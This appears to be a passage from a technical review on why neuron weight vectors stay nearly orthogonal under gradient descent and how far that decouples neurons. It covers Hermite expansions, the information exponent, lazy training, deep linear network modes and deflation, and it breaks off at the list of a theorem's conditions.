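# Near-orthogonality of learned features under gradient descent, and what it explains about feature learning and generalisation

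## Near-orthogonal vectors and the forces between neurons

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts them little by little until the function's outputs match a set of examples. The simplest networks that show the behaviour of interest here have a single hidden layer of neurons, or units, each with one incoming weight for every coordinate of the input. These incoming weights form a vector whose direction determines which inputs make the neuron's output large. Feature learning occurs when training turns the weight vectors toward directions along which the right answer varies, called feature directions.

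Proofs about feature learning are difficult because all the neurons train at once, and the motion of each depends on all the others. Many proofs simplify the problem by using the fact that weight vectors in a high-dimensional space start out almost at right angles to one another. Under some conditions, each neuron then moves roughly as if the others were absent, so the proof can analyse one neuron at a time.

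Whether any of this makes a network better is a separate question, usually judged by generalisation, meaning error on new data. *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, 2018) defines the generalisation error as the expected loss on an example from the same source as the training data. A network can fit its training examples perfectly and still have a high generalisation error.

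### Why random directions are almost perpendicular

The overlap of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For vectors of length one, it equals their dot product.

The overlap between a fixed unit vector v and a random unit vector u in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d in size. If we rotate the coordinates so that v lies along the first axis, the overlap is the first coordinate of u. The squares of u's d coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each has an average of 1/d. For d = 1,000, the typical overlap is about 0.03, which corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees.

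Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, derived the distribution of the angle θ between two random vectors in d dimensions. Its probability density is proportional to (sin θ)^(d−2). In two dimensions every angle is equally likely, but for large d the angles concentrate near 90 degrees, and the overlaps are very close to normally distributed with standard deviation 1/√d. They also found that, among n random vectors, d times the square of the largest overlap is about 4 log n − log log n, plus a random term that does not grow with n. For 100 vectors in 1,000 dimensions, which make 4,950 pairs, this gives a largest overlap of about 0.12, or an angle of 83 degrees. For a million random vectors in the same space, the largest overlap would be only about 0.22, although no more than 1,000 vectors can be exactly perpendicular there.

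Nearly all networks start from random weights, so near-orthogonality at the start of training comes automatically. (A separate body of theory assumes that the training examples, not the weights, are nearly orthogonal.) How the weights' near-orthogonality changes during training depends on the forces between neurons.

### The pull and the push

A two-layer network computes

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ · x)

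where x is the input, wᵢ the incoming weight vector of neuron i, aᵢ its outgoing weight, and σ a fixed nonlinear function, the activation. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Let y(x) be the target, the function to be learned. In much of this theory the target is itself a small network, the teacher, and the network in training is the student. The squared loss is half the average of (y(x) − f(x))². Gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps, moves each weight vector in the direction that lowers this loss fastest:

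dwᵢ/dt = aᵢ E[(y(x) − f(x)) σ′(wᵢ · x) x]

with E for the average over inputs. The other neurons enter only through f, that is, through the residual y − f, a point on which Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, build their theory. Writing f out as a sum splits the force in two:

dwᵢ/dt = aᵢ E[y(x) σ′(wᵢ · x) x] − Σⱼ aᵢaⱼ E[σ(wⱼ · x) σ′(wᵢ · x) x]

The first term is a pull from the target, and it depends on the network only through neuron i's own weights. The sum is a push from the neurons, with one contribution for each j. The j = i contribution only limits the neuron's own growth. When two neurons have outgoing weights of the same sign, the push drives them apart, because two neurons doing the same job overshoot the target and the loss falls if they become less alike. When the signs are opposite, the same term can draw them together.

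Mei and colleagues make the same split in the loss itself. Each neuron has a potential energy set by the target, each pair of neurons has an interaction energy, and the neurons behave like the particles of a gas. The dynamics are decoupled when the interaction terms are small enough to ignore. Some analyses remove these terms by using the correlation loss, which rewards agreement between f and y but omits the f² term, leaving only the pull toward the target. *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow* (Şimşek, Bendjeddou and Hsu, 2025) uses this loss to get a perfectly decoupled system. This makes the theorems cleaner, but it assumes the decoupling that one might have wanted to prove.

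### What an overlap of 0.03 is worth

How hard do two neurons push on each other when their overlap is 0.03? It depends on the shape of σ, and for Gaussian inputs (every coordinate an independent standard normal variable) the answer is exact. It uses the Hermite polynomials, which begin

h₀ = 1, h₁ = z, h₂ = (z² − 1)/√2, h₃ = (z³ − 3z)/√6.

If z is a standard normal variable, the product of two different Hermite polynomials averages to zero and the square of any one of them averages to 1. Any reasonable activation splits into a sum σ(z) = c₀ + c₁h₁(z) + c₂h₂(z) + …, its Hermite expansion, in which cₖ measures how much of σ is of degree k. The useful fact, which Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) put at the centre of *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization*, is that for unit vectors u and v with overlap ρ,

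E[hₖ(u · x) hₗ(v · x)] = ρᵏ if k = l, and 0 otherwise.

For degree 1, the average of (u · x)(v · x) is ρ = u · v. For degree 2, the average of (u · x)²(v · x)² is 1 + 2ρ², and the subtractions and the division in h₂ reduce this to ρ². The interaction energy of two neurons with unit weight vectors is therefore c₀² + c₁²ρ + c₂²ρ² + c₃²ρ³ + ….

| Degree | Interaction at overlap 0.03 | Interaction at overlap 0.12 | Turning force at overlap 0.03 |
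|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0009 | 0.014 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.00003 | 0.0017 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.0000008 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |

At degree 4, an overlap of 0.03 between two neurons contributes 0.03⁴, which is less than one part in a million. Nearly orthogonal neurons whose activation has only high-degree parts therefore have practically no effect on each other, and much of the theory of decoupled training relies on this calculation.

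The last column shows why the low degrees need caution. The force that turns a weight vector is the slope of the energy, so it is proportional to kρᵏ⁻¹, one power of ρ lower than the energy, as in the gradient given by Şimşek and colleagues. At degree 1, this force does not depend on the overlap at all. Degree 0 exerts no turning force but acts at full strength on the sizes of the weights. Two exactly perpendicular ReLU neurons still interact at 1/π, or about a third, of the strength of each neuron's interaction with itself, entirely because of the constant term.

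There is a second catch. The pull from the target obeys the same power law. A random weight vector has an overlap of about 0.03 with each target direction too, so near-orthogonality weakens the pull as much as it weakens the push. Something else has to tip the balance, and that something is size. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, study a student in which each neuron's outgoing weight is tied to the length of its incoming vector, and they write the loss out term by term. The pull between student neuron i and a target neuron of strength a is proportional to

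a × (length of i)² × overlapᵏ

and the push between student neurons i and j to

(length of i)² × (length of j)² × overlapᵏ.

At equal overlap, the ratio of push to pull is (length of j)²/a. If every neuron starts at length 0.01 and the target neuron has strength a = 1, each push is one ten-thousandth of the pull. If the neurons start at length 1, each push is comparable to the pull, and the number of neurons also matters. For example, 1,000 neurons in 1,000 dimensions each contribute a degree-2 interaction of about 1/1,000, which adds up to about 1.

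### Small and standard starts

The size of the initial weights therefore matters. Under small initialisation, the weights start so small that the network's output is negligible early in training. Ren and colleagues use a starting length of one over a high power of d. Under standard initialisation, each weight vector starts with a length of about 1, as in Zhou and colleagues' set-up, and the output matters from the first step.

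With a small initialisation, neurons can stay decoupled for a long time, because each must grow by a huge factor before it contributes anything to the residual. This gives its direction time to settle. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes this as early directional convergence, in which the weights converge in direction while their norms stay near zero. Kunin and colleagues call such neurons dormant and approximate each one's motion by an equation that contains no other dormant neuron. A standard initialisation has no such decoupled period, and Zhou and colleagues object that much of the literature has made its theorems tractable by choosing settings in which neurons hardly interact, such as small initialisation and the correlation loss.

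### The information exponent

The feeble pull at the start has a cost, which is time. Suppose the target is a single neuron, and let k be the lowest degree, constant excluded, that appears in its Hermite expansion. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, call this number the information exponent. While the overlap ρ with the target direction is small, it grows roughly as

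dρ/dt = c ρᵏ⁻¹

from a starting value near 1/√d. For k = 1 the speed is constant. For k = 2 the growth is exponential and takes a time of order log d. For k of 3 or more the time is of order d^(k/2 − 1), so in 1,000 dimensions a target of exponent 4 needs on the order of 1,000 time units where one of exponent 2 needs about 7. Şimşek and colleagues prove that the same times (for exponents of 2 and up) hold for a target with several directions, perpendicular or not.

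Ben Arous and colleagues used this to work out how many examples online SGD needs, where online SGD is stochastic gradient descent that uses a fresh example at every step. Up to logarithmic factors, the number grows as d for exponents 1 and 2, and as dᵏ⁻¹ for an exponent k of 3 or more. ReLU and sigmoid targets have exponent 1, while x² and |x| have exponent 2. The function x³ has exponent 1, but x³ − 3x has exponent 3. In their simulations with 3,000 dimensions, runs on x² used 300,000 examples and runs on x³ − 3x used 90 million, almost all of them before the overlap became noticeable. When the student started at an overlap of 0.5, it learned both targets quickly.

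So a high exponent makes the neurons nearly independent for the same reason that it makes learning slow. Ren and colleagues assume an exponent above 2 because this lets them prove that the neurons approximately decouple.

The exponent, though, measures a target's difficulty only for one family of algorithms. Transforming the labels first can expose a lower degree. For example, squaring the outputs of x³ − 3x produces a degree-2 part. For targets with several directions, *The Generative Leap* (2025) defines an exponent that allows for any such transformation and proves that this new exponent never exceeds the corresponding information exponent. The new exponent is at most 2 for almost all common targets, according to *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025).

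### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"The neurons are orthogonal" can mean that their weight vectors are nearly perpendicular. People also use it loosely to mean that the neurons move independently, or that they end up learning different features. Small examples show that these properties don't always occur together.

Neurons with perpendicular weight vectors need not move independently. If the neurons are linear, with σ(z) = z, and the inputs are Gaussian, the force on w₁ from w₂ is −a₁a₂w₂ whatever the angle between them, so it is no weaker when they are perpendicular.

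Independent neurons can learn the same feature. Under the correlation loss, no neuron affects any other, and Şimşek and colleagues prove that when the target directions are perpendicular, each neuron converges to the nearest one. If each of ten neurons is equally likely to converge to any of ten targets, the chance that every target gets its own neuron is 10!/10¹⁰, about 1 in 2,750. Şimşek and colleagues address this by using around k log k neurons for k targets. Neurons that converge to the same target start nearly perpendicular and end up parallel, so neither independence nor a near-orthogonal start keeps weights orthogonal.

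Neurons aligned with different features need not be perpendicular. If the target has two directions 60 degrees apart, a student that recovers both has weight vectors with an overlap of 0.5. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in networks trained on clustered data. Many neurons specialised, each aligning with the directions relevant to a single cluster, even when different clusters had non-perpendicular directions.

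Neurons can learn different features without having moved independently. Suppose two neurons trained under the squared loss both lean toward the same target direction, with one slightly ahead. The one ahead grows and fits that part of the target, which removes it from the residual (called deflation). The other neuron is then no longer pulled in that direction and turns toward whatever is left in the residual. The two neurons end up with different features because they interacted. Under the correlation loss, both would have learned the first direction from the same start.

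### Orthogonal because nothing moved

Lazy training causes the most confusion, because the weights are near-orthogonal from beginning to end. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) describes this regime, in which the hidden weights barely move and the network behaves throughout training like its first-order approximation around the starting weights. The network acts as a kernel method, in which the random initialisation fixes the features and training only chooses how to combine them linearly.

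A network can fit the data with little feature learning when its output is multiplied by a large factor α, because weight changes of order 1/α are then enough. Large initial weights have the same effect if the initial output stays moderate. Great width also has this effect under some ways of scaling the output, but under others an infinitely wide network does learn features.

In this lazy regime the overlaps hardly change. If each unit weight vector moves by a small distance δ, no overlap can change by much more than 2δ, so a pair that started at 0.03 finishes near 0.03. The weights are therefore still nearly orthogonal after training, but only because they were initialized randomly.

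Chizat and colleagues compared the regimes on a target made of three ReLU neurons. The student fitted the training data almost exactly from both small and large starting weights, but it recovered the three target directions only from small ones. In 100 dimensions, its error on new data rose with the scale of the starting weights. They also trained two deep networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The ordinary versions reached 90% and 91% accuracy on new images, while the versions trained in the lazy regime reached 62% and 57%. Much of this gap comes from the lazy versions' failure to fit their own training images, on which they reached only 61% and 55%, so the three-neuron experiment is better evidence about generalisation.

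Pairwise overlaps can also stay small when training has aligned the neurons as a group. In *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, Demir and Doğan (2026) studied the part of each weight vector that is perpendicular to everything the target depends on. In a network with 1,000 neurons and 1,000 input dimensions, training gave these parts a shared direction. It accounted for only about 5.5% of their average squared length, which, if spread evenly, would shift the overlap of any one pair by about 0.05, hardly more than chance produces. But the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of dot products, which measures how strongly the whole set lines up along one direction, was 63, compared with at most about 4 for random weights. This alignment was harmful in simulations with ReLU students, where freezing the perpendicular directions at their random starting values gave lower error on new data than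 training them.

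## Deep linear networks, where each mode of the data is learned separately

The oldest exact result on decoupled training is for networks made entirely of linear neurons. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) showed that for certain starting weights, training these networks splits into independent one-dimensional problems. In the earlier example of two linear neurons, the interaction between the neurons was equally strong whatever the angle between their incoming weights. The networks in the 2013 paper differ in having several outputs, so each neuron's outgoing weights also form a vector, and these vectors can be perpendicular too.

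A two-layer linear network computes f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ(wᵢ · x), where aᵢ has one entry for each output. A linear network can only represent a linear function of x, however many layers it has. But its layers multiply one another, so its training is nonlinear, and the loss shows the plateaus and sudden drops also seen in larger networks.

### One equation for each mode

Let C = E[y xᵀ] be the input-output correlation, the matrix of average products between each target output and each input coordinate. The singular value decomposition writes it as

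C = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The v's are perpendicular unit vectors in input space, the u's are perpendicular unit vectors in output space, and the s's are positive strengths in decreasing order. Each term is a mode, which links one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs. In a table of animals and their properties, the strongest mode might separate birds from fish, and a weaker mode might separate canaries from robins.

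Suppose the inputs are whitened, meaning that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Gradient flow on the squared loss is then

dwᵢ/dt = Cᵀaᵢ − Σⱼ (aᵢ · aⱼ) wⱼ

daᵢ/dt = C wᵢ − Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ) aⱼ

One neuron's effect on the updates to another's incoming weights depends on the overlap between their outgoing weights, and vice versa. If the neurons' incoming weight vectors are perpendicular to each other, and so are their outgoing ones, no neuron affects another's updates.

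Now start each neuron on a mode of its own, with w = p v and a = q u. Its two lengths obey dp/dt = q(s − pq) and dq/dt = p(s − pq), and its directions never change. If the start is also balanced, with p = q, the two lengths stay equal, and the strength m = pq with which the network represents the mode follows

dm/dt = 2m(s − m)

m(t) = s / (1 + (s/m₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

where m₀ is the starting strength. This is an S-shaped curve. The strength first grows exponentially at rate 2s, reaches half its final value at time ln(s/m₀ − 1)/(2s), and levels off at s. For two modes of strength 3 and 1 that both start at 0.001, the formula gives:

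| Time | Strong mode (final value 3) | Weak mode (final value 1) | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.007 | 3.99 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.96 | 0.001 |

The strong mode is half learned at time 1.33 and the weak one at 3.45. By time 2, the network has learned almost all of the strong mode and very little of the weak one.

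This order comes from depth, not from the modes' independence. With L layers of weights, the equation of Saxe and colleagues becomes dm/dt = L m^(2−2/L)(s − m). For a single layer this is dm/dt = s − m, so the modes are still independent, but at any given time they have all completed the same fraction of their growth. With two or more layers, the factor m^(2−2/L) makes a mode's growth rate depend on the strength it already has, and strong modes complete their growth sooner.

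### How exact the separation is

The separation is exact if the inputs are whitened and the starting weights line up with the modes. Correlated inputs generally rotate the weights out of alignment with the modes, but Saxe and colleagues show that the modes are still learned separately if the principal axes of the inputs coincide with the v's.

The aligned start can also spread each mode over all the neurons, because rotating the hidden layer leaves the network's function unchanged. The modes still move independently, but the neurons can overlap heavily. If the two modes in the example are spread over 100 neurons, at time 2 most of the incoming weight vectors lie close to the line through v₁, even though the modes have not affected each other. So the oldest case of decoupled training does not need near-orthogonal neurons.

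A random start is neither aligned nor balanced. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) notes that random Gaussian weights violate the balance condition, while weights of exactly zero satisfy it trivially. Small random weights come close to meeting both conditions after a little training. While the weights are tiny, the pushes are negligible, and within each mode the incoming component w · v and the outgoing component a · u each change at s times the value of the other. Their sum grows as e^(st) and their difference shrinks as e^(−st), which balances them. Components outside the modes do not grow.

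The loss also penalises any remaining interference. Written in terms of the modes, it is half the sum of the squared errors (s − m)² plus half the sum of the squared cross-terms, which measure how strongly the network sends one mode's input pattern to another's output pattern. In simulations by Saxe and colleagues, networks with small random starting weights closely followed the exact curves.

Real training takes steps of finite size. With an aligned start, the modes are still learned separately, because each step moves the weights along their own mode. But steps that are too large can prevent convergence. Near the solution, the loss has curvature 2s along a mode of strength s, so the step size must be below 1/s for the strongest mode, or below 1/3 in the example. Following the S-curve closely requires much smaller steps. The weakest mode determines how long training lasts, so data with a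 wide range of strengths need many steps.

The noise from training on a random sample of examples at each step seems to matter less. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, derived a separate noisy equation for each mode, assuming aligned, balanced weights. The noise along a mode peaks before the network has fully learned that mode, but it does not fundamentally change the order in which the network learns the modes. Their experiments showed qualitatively the same behaviour without alignment or balance.

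### Separate groups of neurons for separate classes

A similar result holds for nonlinear networks under stronger assumptions. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) study ReLU networks that sort inputs into two classes. They assume that dot products between inputs are positive within a class and zero or negative across classes, and that each neuron starts out active on only one class, with an outgoing weight of the right sign. They prove that this division of the neurons lasts throughout training. An example from one class changes only the weights of that class's neurons, so the two groups learn like separate networks.

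The flat half of the ReLU blocks the forces here, because an inactive neuron receives no gradient. Neurons in the same group can point in the same direction without spoiling the result. If each class also consists of a single repeated input, its learning curve is S-shaped, and its learning time is roughly inversely proportional to the product of the input's length and the class's share of the data. With inputs of equal length, a class that makes up 80% of the data reaches a given accuracy in about a quarter of the time the other class takes.

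Random weights rarely satisfy the second assumption, since many neurons respond to both classes at the start. For two perpendicular inputs, one from each class, Tachet des Combes and colleagues show that such a neuron almost always ends up responding to just one of them. But a neuron whose outgoing weight has the wrong sign can switch off permanently. If it is the only neuron for its class, the network's confidence on that class never exceeds 50%.

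Features within a class can still depend on each other even when the classes are learned independently. Tachet des Combes and colleagues describe "gradient starvation", in which frequent features prevent the network from learning rarer ones that are equally informative. Once the network can use a frequent feature to classify an example confidently, little error remains to drive learning of the others.

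### From saddle to saddle

Smaller starting weights separate the stages more clearly. If both modes in the example start at one millionth, they reach half strength at times 2.5 and 6.9, with a long plateau in between. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) gives the limit as the starting scale goes to zero. In this limit, each mode switches on abruptly at time 1/(2s), measured in units of the logarithm of one over the starting scale. This time is 1/6 for the strong mode and 1/2 for the weak one.

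During a plateau the network sits near a saddle point of the loss, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in at least one direction. The first saddle is the network with all weights at zero, and the next is the network that has learned only the strongest mode. Giving a missing mode of strength s a small strength ε² in the network changes the loss by −sε² + ε⁴/2, which is negative for small ε. The survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) traces the proof that every local minimum of a linear network's squared loss is a global one and every other critical point is a saddle.

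With two modes, a network could stall at three saddle points, where it has learned neither mode, only the strong one, or only the weak one. When the initial weights are small, training passes near the first two and skips the third, a pattern called saddle-to-saddle learning. Researchers have proved versions of it for linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks on particular training data, but *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* lists describing the whole course of training in deeper networks as an open problem.

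### Alternating Gradient Flows

Kunin and colleagues extend this account to two-layer networks with other activations. Their procedure, Alternating Gradient Flows, approximates training from very small initial weights by repeating two steps.

In the first step, each dormant neuron (one still near zero) has a utility,

Uᵢ = E[fᵢ(x) · r(x)]

where fᵢ is the neuron's own contribution to the output and r is the residual left by the active neurons. The utility measures how well that contribution matches the remaining error. Each dormant neuron independently turns toward higher utility, and it grows faster the higher its utility is. The first to reach length 1 becomes active.

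In the second step, all the active neurons adjust jointly until the loss stops falling, though some can become dormant again in the process. The new residual changes the utility of the dormant neurons, and the first step begins again. The neurons are therefore decoupled only while they are dormant.

This reproduces the timing found by Saxe and colleagues. In a linear network, the highest utility of a neuron of length 1 is s/2, which makes its length grow at rate s. A neuron that starts at length ε therefore becomes active after a time of about ln(1/ε)/s. Since m₀ is of order ε², this agrees with ln(1/m₀)/(2s) when ε is small.

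Kunin and colleagues apply the procedure to four kinds of network:

| Network | What each round adds | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal linear | One input coefficient | Proof of agreement with gradient flow as the start shrinks to zero |
| Fully connected linear | One mode | Conjecture, with matching simulations |
| Linear attention, a simplified transformer | One principal component of the inputs | Agreement with an earlier analysis and with simulations; lower bounds on the timing |
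| Quadratic, trained on modular addition | One frequency (a Fourier feature) | Proofs for the separate steps, on the assumption that a group of neurons activates together |

In a diagonal linear network, each input coordinate has its own neuron, and the coordinate's coefficient is the product of that neuron's two weights. Active neurons can still interact because the inputs may be correlated. A coefficient can change sign only if its neuron first becomes dormant.

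The fully connected case needs a change of variables, because if each neuron maximised its utility independently, all of them would converge to the strongest mode. Kunin and colleagues therefore replace the neurons with perpendicular basis vectors, each of which can converge to a different mode. Their conjecture also covers inputs that are not whitened and whose axes do not match the modes, and it predicted the simulated learning curves well in that case too.

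No one has yet proved in general that the procedure matches gradient flow, and the theory does not extend beyond two layers. Kunin and colleagues point out that loss curves in practice often show no visible steps. They suggest that a smooth curve might be the sum of many small steps. This would reconcile the theory with smooth curves, but it also makes the theory harder to test.

### Strong modes first, noise later

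Because the modes are learned separately, a network can learn the signal in its training data before it fits the noise, which has modes of its own. *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning* (Lampinen and Ganguli, 2018) analyses this for a linear student trained on the noisy outputs of a linear teacher. The teacher has a few modes, while the noise spreads over many weaker ones. The student learns the strong teacher modes first, and its error on new data falls. It then starts to fit the noise, and its error on new data rises while the training error keeps falling.

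Their formulas show how much the stopping time can matter. In one case, the teacher has a single mode of strength 3 and 50 outputs, and the student trains on 100 perpendicular inputs with noise at their standard level. The teacher's mode appears in the training data at strength 3.25, and the noise modes range from 0.29 to 1.71. A student that starts with small enough weights and stops at the best time reaches a test error of about 0.16, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. If it trains until it fits the data exactly, its test error is about 5.6.

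In this set-up, early stopping can't recover a teacher mode weaker than about 0.84, because it leaves no detectable trace in the strongest modes of the training data. Above that threshold, the best achievable error depends mainly on the task and hardly at all on the number of hidden neurons. In simulations, networks with small random initial weights lagged slightly behind those with aligned initial weights but reached almost the same minimum error.

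Gradient descent also doesn't make the best use of the separation, because it has one stopping time for all the modes. By the time it has learned a weaker teacher mode, it has overshot the best value for a stronger one. In the example above, the best value for the student is 2.75, but it ends at 3.25. Lampinen and Ganguli give an algorithm that sets each mode's strength individually and discards the noise modes, and they prove that its test error is never higher than that of early stopping.

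Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, found that large initial weights harm generalisation in deep linear networks when data are limited. Gradient descent does not remove initial weights in input directions along which the training examples never vary, and new examples may well vary in those directions.

In Lampinen and Ganguli's simulations, nonlinear networks went through the same stages but began to overfit earlier, especially the deeper ones. The researchers suggest this happens because the modes no longer stay separate, so noise can "stow away" on a strong mode that the network has already learned. If they are right, separate modes give linear networks some protection against noise, but the simulations don't isolate this cause.

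### When early feature learning gives no advantage

Aligning features with the target does not always improve predictions. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, analysed a very wide linear network after a single gradient step from ordinary random weights. The step adds one target-aligned component to the features in every hidden layer, and this component is stronger in later layers. They then compared the new features with the original ones by fitting the outputs with ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients.

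For any given penalty, using the new features multiplies the old predictions by a constant of at least 1. Ridge regression shrinks predictions to limit the effect of noise, and feature learning partly reverses the shrinkage. This reduces the average error along directions that matter for the target, but it amplifies noise along the others.

Whether this trade helps depends on the inputs. Bhandarkar and Hanin consider data with fewer examples than dimensions, where the inputs may vary more along one dominant direction than along the rest. They prove that the step gives no advantage if the inputs are isotropic (varying equally in every direction) or if the dominant direction is orthogonal to the target. In both cases, ridge regression on the original features with a well-chosen penalty does at least as well as ridge regression after the step, whatever the penalty and step size.

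One gradient step can improve generalisation in a linear network when the inputs have a strong dominant direction that is partly aligned with the target. Suppose there are a fifth as many examples as dimensions, and the variance along the dominant direction is 11 times that along each other direction. The step then provably helps when the squared overlap between the dominant direction and the target, divided by the noise variance, is between about 0.13 and 0.48. It may also help outside that range. The negative result for isotropic inputs is specific to linear networks. Bhandarkar and Hanin note that one step can improve generalisation on such inputs in a two-layer nonlinear network.

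## Learning a sum of orthogonal features from a very small start

Like the linear targets of the previous section, many nonlinear targets split into perpendicular parts. Ren and colleagues give the fullest proof that a network can learn such parts almost independently. They train all the weights together on the squared loss, so the neurons can interfere with one another. They prove that if the weights start very small, this interference is negligible until it becomes helpful.

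The target is a sum of P neurons,

f*(x) = a₁σ(v₁ · x) + a₂σ(v₂ · x) + … + a_P σ(v_P · x)

The directions v are perpendicular unit vectors, the strengths a are positive with squares that add up to 1, and the inputs are Gaussian. The activation σ is even, meaning that σ(−z) = σ(z), and its information exponent k is above 2, so k is at least 4. The student has m neurons with the same activation and computes

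f(x) = Σᵢ |wᵢ|² σ(ŵᵢ · x)

where |wᵢ| is the length of neuron i's weight vector and ŵᵢ is its direction. Every neuron starts in a random direction with length d^(−C), where C is a large constant, and the student trains by online SGD.

### Direction first, length later

Take the simplest case, σ = h₄, with a single target neuron of strength a. Let z be the square of a student neuron's overlap with the target direction, which starts near 1/d. While all the student neurons are tiny, only the pull from the target matters, and under gradient flow

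dz/dt = 8a z²(1 − z)

As long as z is small, this means that 1/z falls at the constant speed 8a. The overlap therefore shoots up when 1/z gets close to zero, at about time

T = 1/(8a z₀)

where z₀ is the starting value. For a general exponent k, the formula of Ren and colleagues is T = 1/(k(k−2)cₖ² a ρ₀^(k−2)), where ρ₀ is the starting overlap and cₖ is the degree-k coefficient of the activation. Dividing by the step size gives the number of SGD steps. With ρ₀ at about 1/√d, this is the earlier d^(k/2−1), divided by the target's strength.

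Suppose that a = 1 and d = 1,000, and that two neurons start with squared overlaps of 3/d and 1/d. The formula gives d/24, or about 42, for one and d/8, or 125, for the other. The equation for z gives these overlaps while both neurons are still too short to affect the output:

| Time | Overlap of the neuron that starts at z = 3/d | Overlap of the neuron that starts at z = 1/d |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.055 | 0.032 |
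| 20 | 0.076 | 0.034 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.038 |
| 42 | 0.61 | 0.039 |
| 43 | 0.999 | 0.039 |

The leading neuron takes 40 time units to reach an overlap of 0.25 and only 3 more to align almost perfectly. By then the other neuron has hardly turned. A small lead is amplified like this only when the exponent is above 2. At k = 2, z grows at a rate proportional to itself, so both squared overlaps grow by the same factor and a lead of 3 to 1 stays 3 to 1 until the leading neuron is nearly aligned.

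The neuron turns before it grows much. Its squared length grows at rate 4az², and together with the equation for z, this means the squared length equals its starting value divided by √(1 − z). When z reaches 0.99, the squared length has grown only tenfold. It then grows at rate 4a, so a neuron that started at length 10⁻⁶ takes about 7 more time units to reach full size. A neuron therefore has no noticeable effect on the others until it has finished turning.

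With several targets, each neuron has a squared overlap z_p with every target direction p, and

dz_p/dt = 8z_p [a_p z_p(1 − z_p) − Σ_{q≠p} a_q z_q²]

The sum is the amount by which the other targets slow alignment with this one. With ten equally strong targets in 1,000 dimensions and every squared overlap at 1/1,000, it is about 1% of the pull toward the target. It is this small because the target directions are perpendicular, so the pull toward one has no component along another. The slowing can be larger when the targets overlap.

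### Deflation, and which neuron learns which target

Once the leading neuron is aligned, its squared length |w|² grows until it equals a. The net force that turns a second neuron with overlap ρ toward the same target is proportional to (a − |w|²)ρ^(k−1), so it falls to zero as |w|² approaches a, an effect called deflation. In the example, the slower neuron stops turning toward the learned direction at an overlap of about 0.04, and other targets can still attract it.

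The neurons in this network are nearly independent only while they search for their target features. Once a neuron has learned its target, it cancels that target's contribution to the gradient on the other neurons.

Deflation also makes it possible to predict the outcome from the starting weights. Ren and colleagues give each pair of a neuron and a target a score, a × ρ₀^(k−2), which for k = 4 is the strength times the squared overlap. The highest score in the whole table identifies the first target to be learned and the neuron that learns it. Crossing out that row and column and taking the highest remaining score gives the next pair, and so on. They call this greedy maximum selection. Here is an invented example, with the scores multiplied by d:

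| | Target A (strength 1) | Target B (strength 1/2) | Target C (strength 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Neuron 2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Neuron 3 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Neuron 4 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Neuron 1 aligns with target A at about time d/24. Neuron 3 also turns toward A at first, but that pull disappears and the neuron aligns with C at time d/12. Neuron 4 aligns with B at time d/8. The student learns C before the stronger target B because neuron 3 started unusually close to C. Neuron 2 is left without a target, and the theorem guarantees that such neurons stay negligibly short.

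The idea of deflation comes from work on tensors, which are arrays of numbers with several indices. For σ = h₄, fitting the network amounts to writing a four-index tensor as a sum of simple terms, one for each neuron. Deflation, a standard algorithm for this, finds the largest term, subtracts it and repeats on the remainder. Ge, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Deflation Process in Over-parametrized Tensor Decomposition*, showed that gradient flow does much the same without explicit subtraction. In one simulation, they used 50 neurons of starting length 10⁻¹⁵ to fit five perpendicular components in 10 dimensions, each 1.2 times as strong as the next. The loss fell in steps as the neurons fitted the components in order, from strongest to weakest.

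Their proof, however, needed two changes to gradient flow. Partway through each stage, they restarted the neurons that were still small, so that later stages also began from fresh random directions. They also added a small penalty on the weights to stop aligned neurons from drifting away. In their example of this drift, two neurons lie close to the same target but deviate from it in opposite directions. The smaller one turns further away because this brings the average of the two closer to the target. Ren and colleagues need neither change, because under their conditions exactly one neuron grows for each target.

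### What the theorem requires

The theorem has four main conditions, given here for learning all P targets, with constants and logarithms left out:

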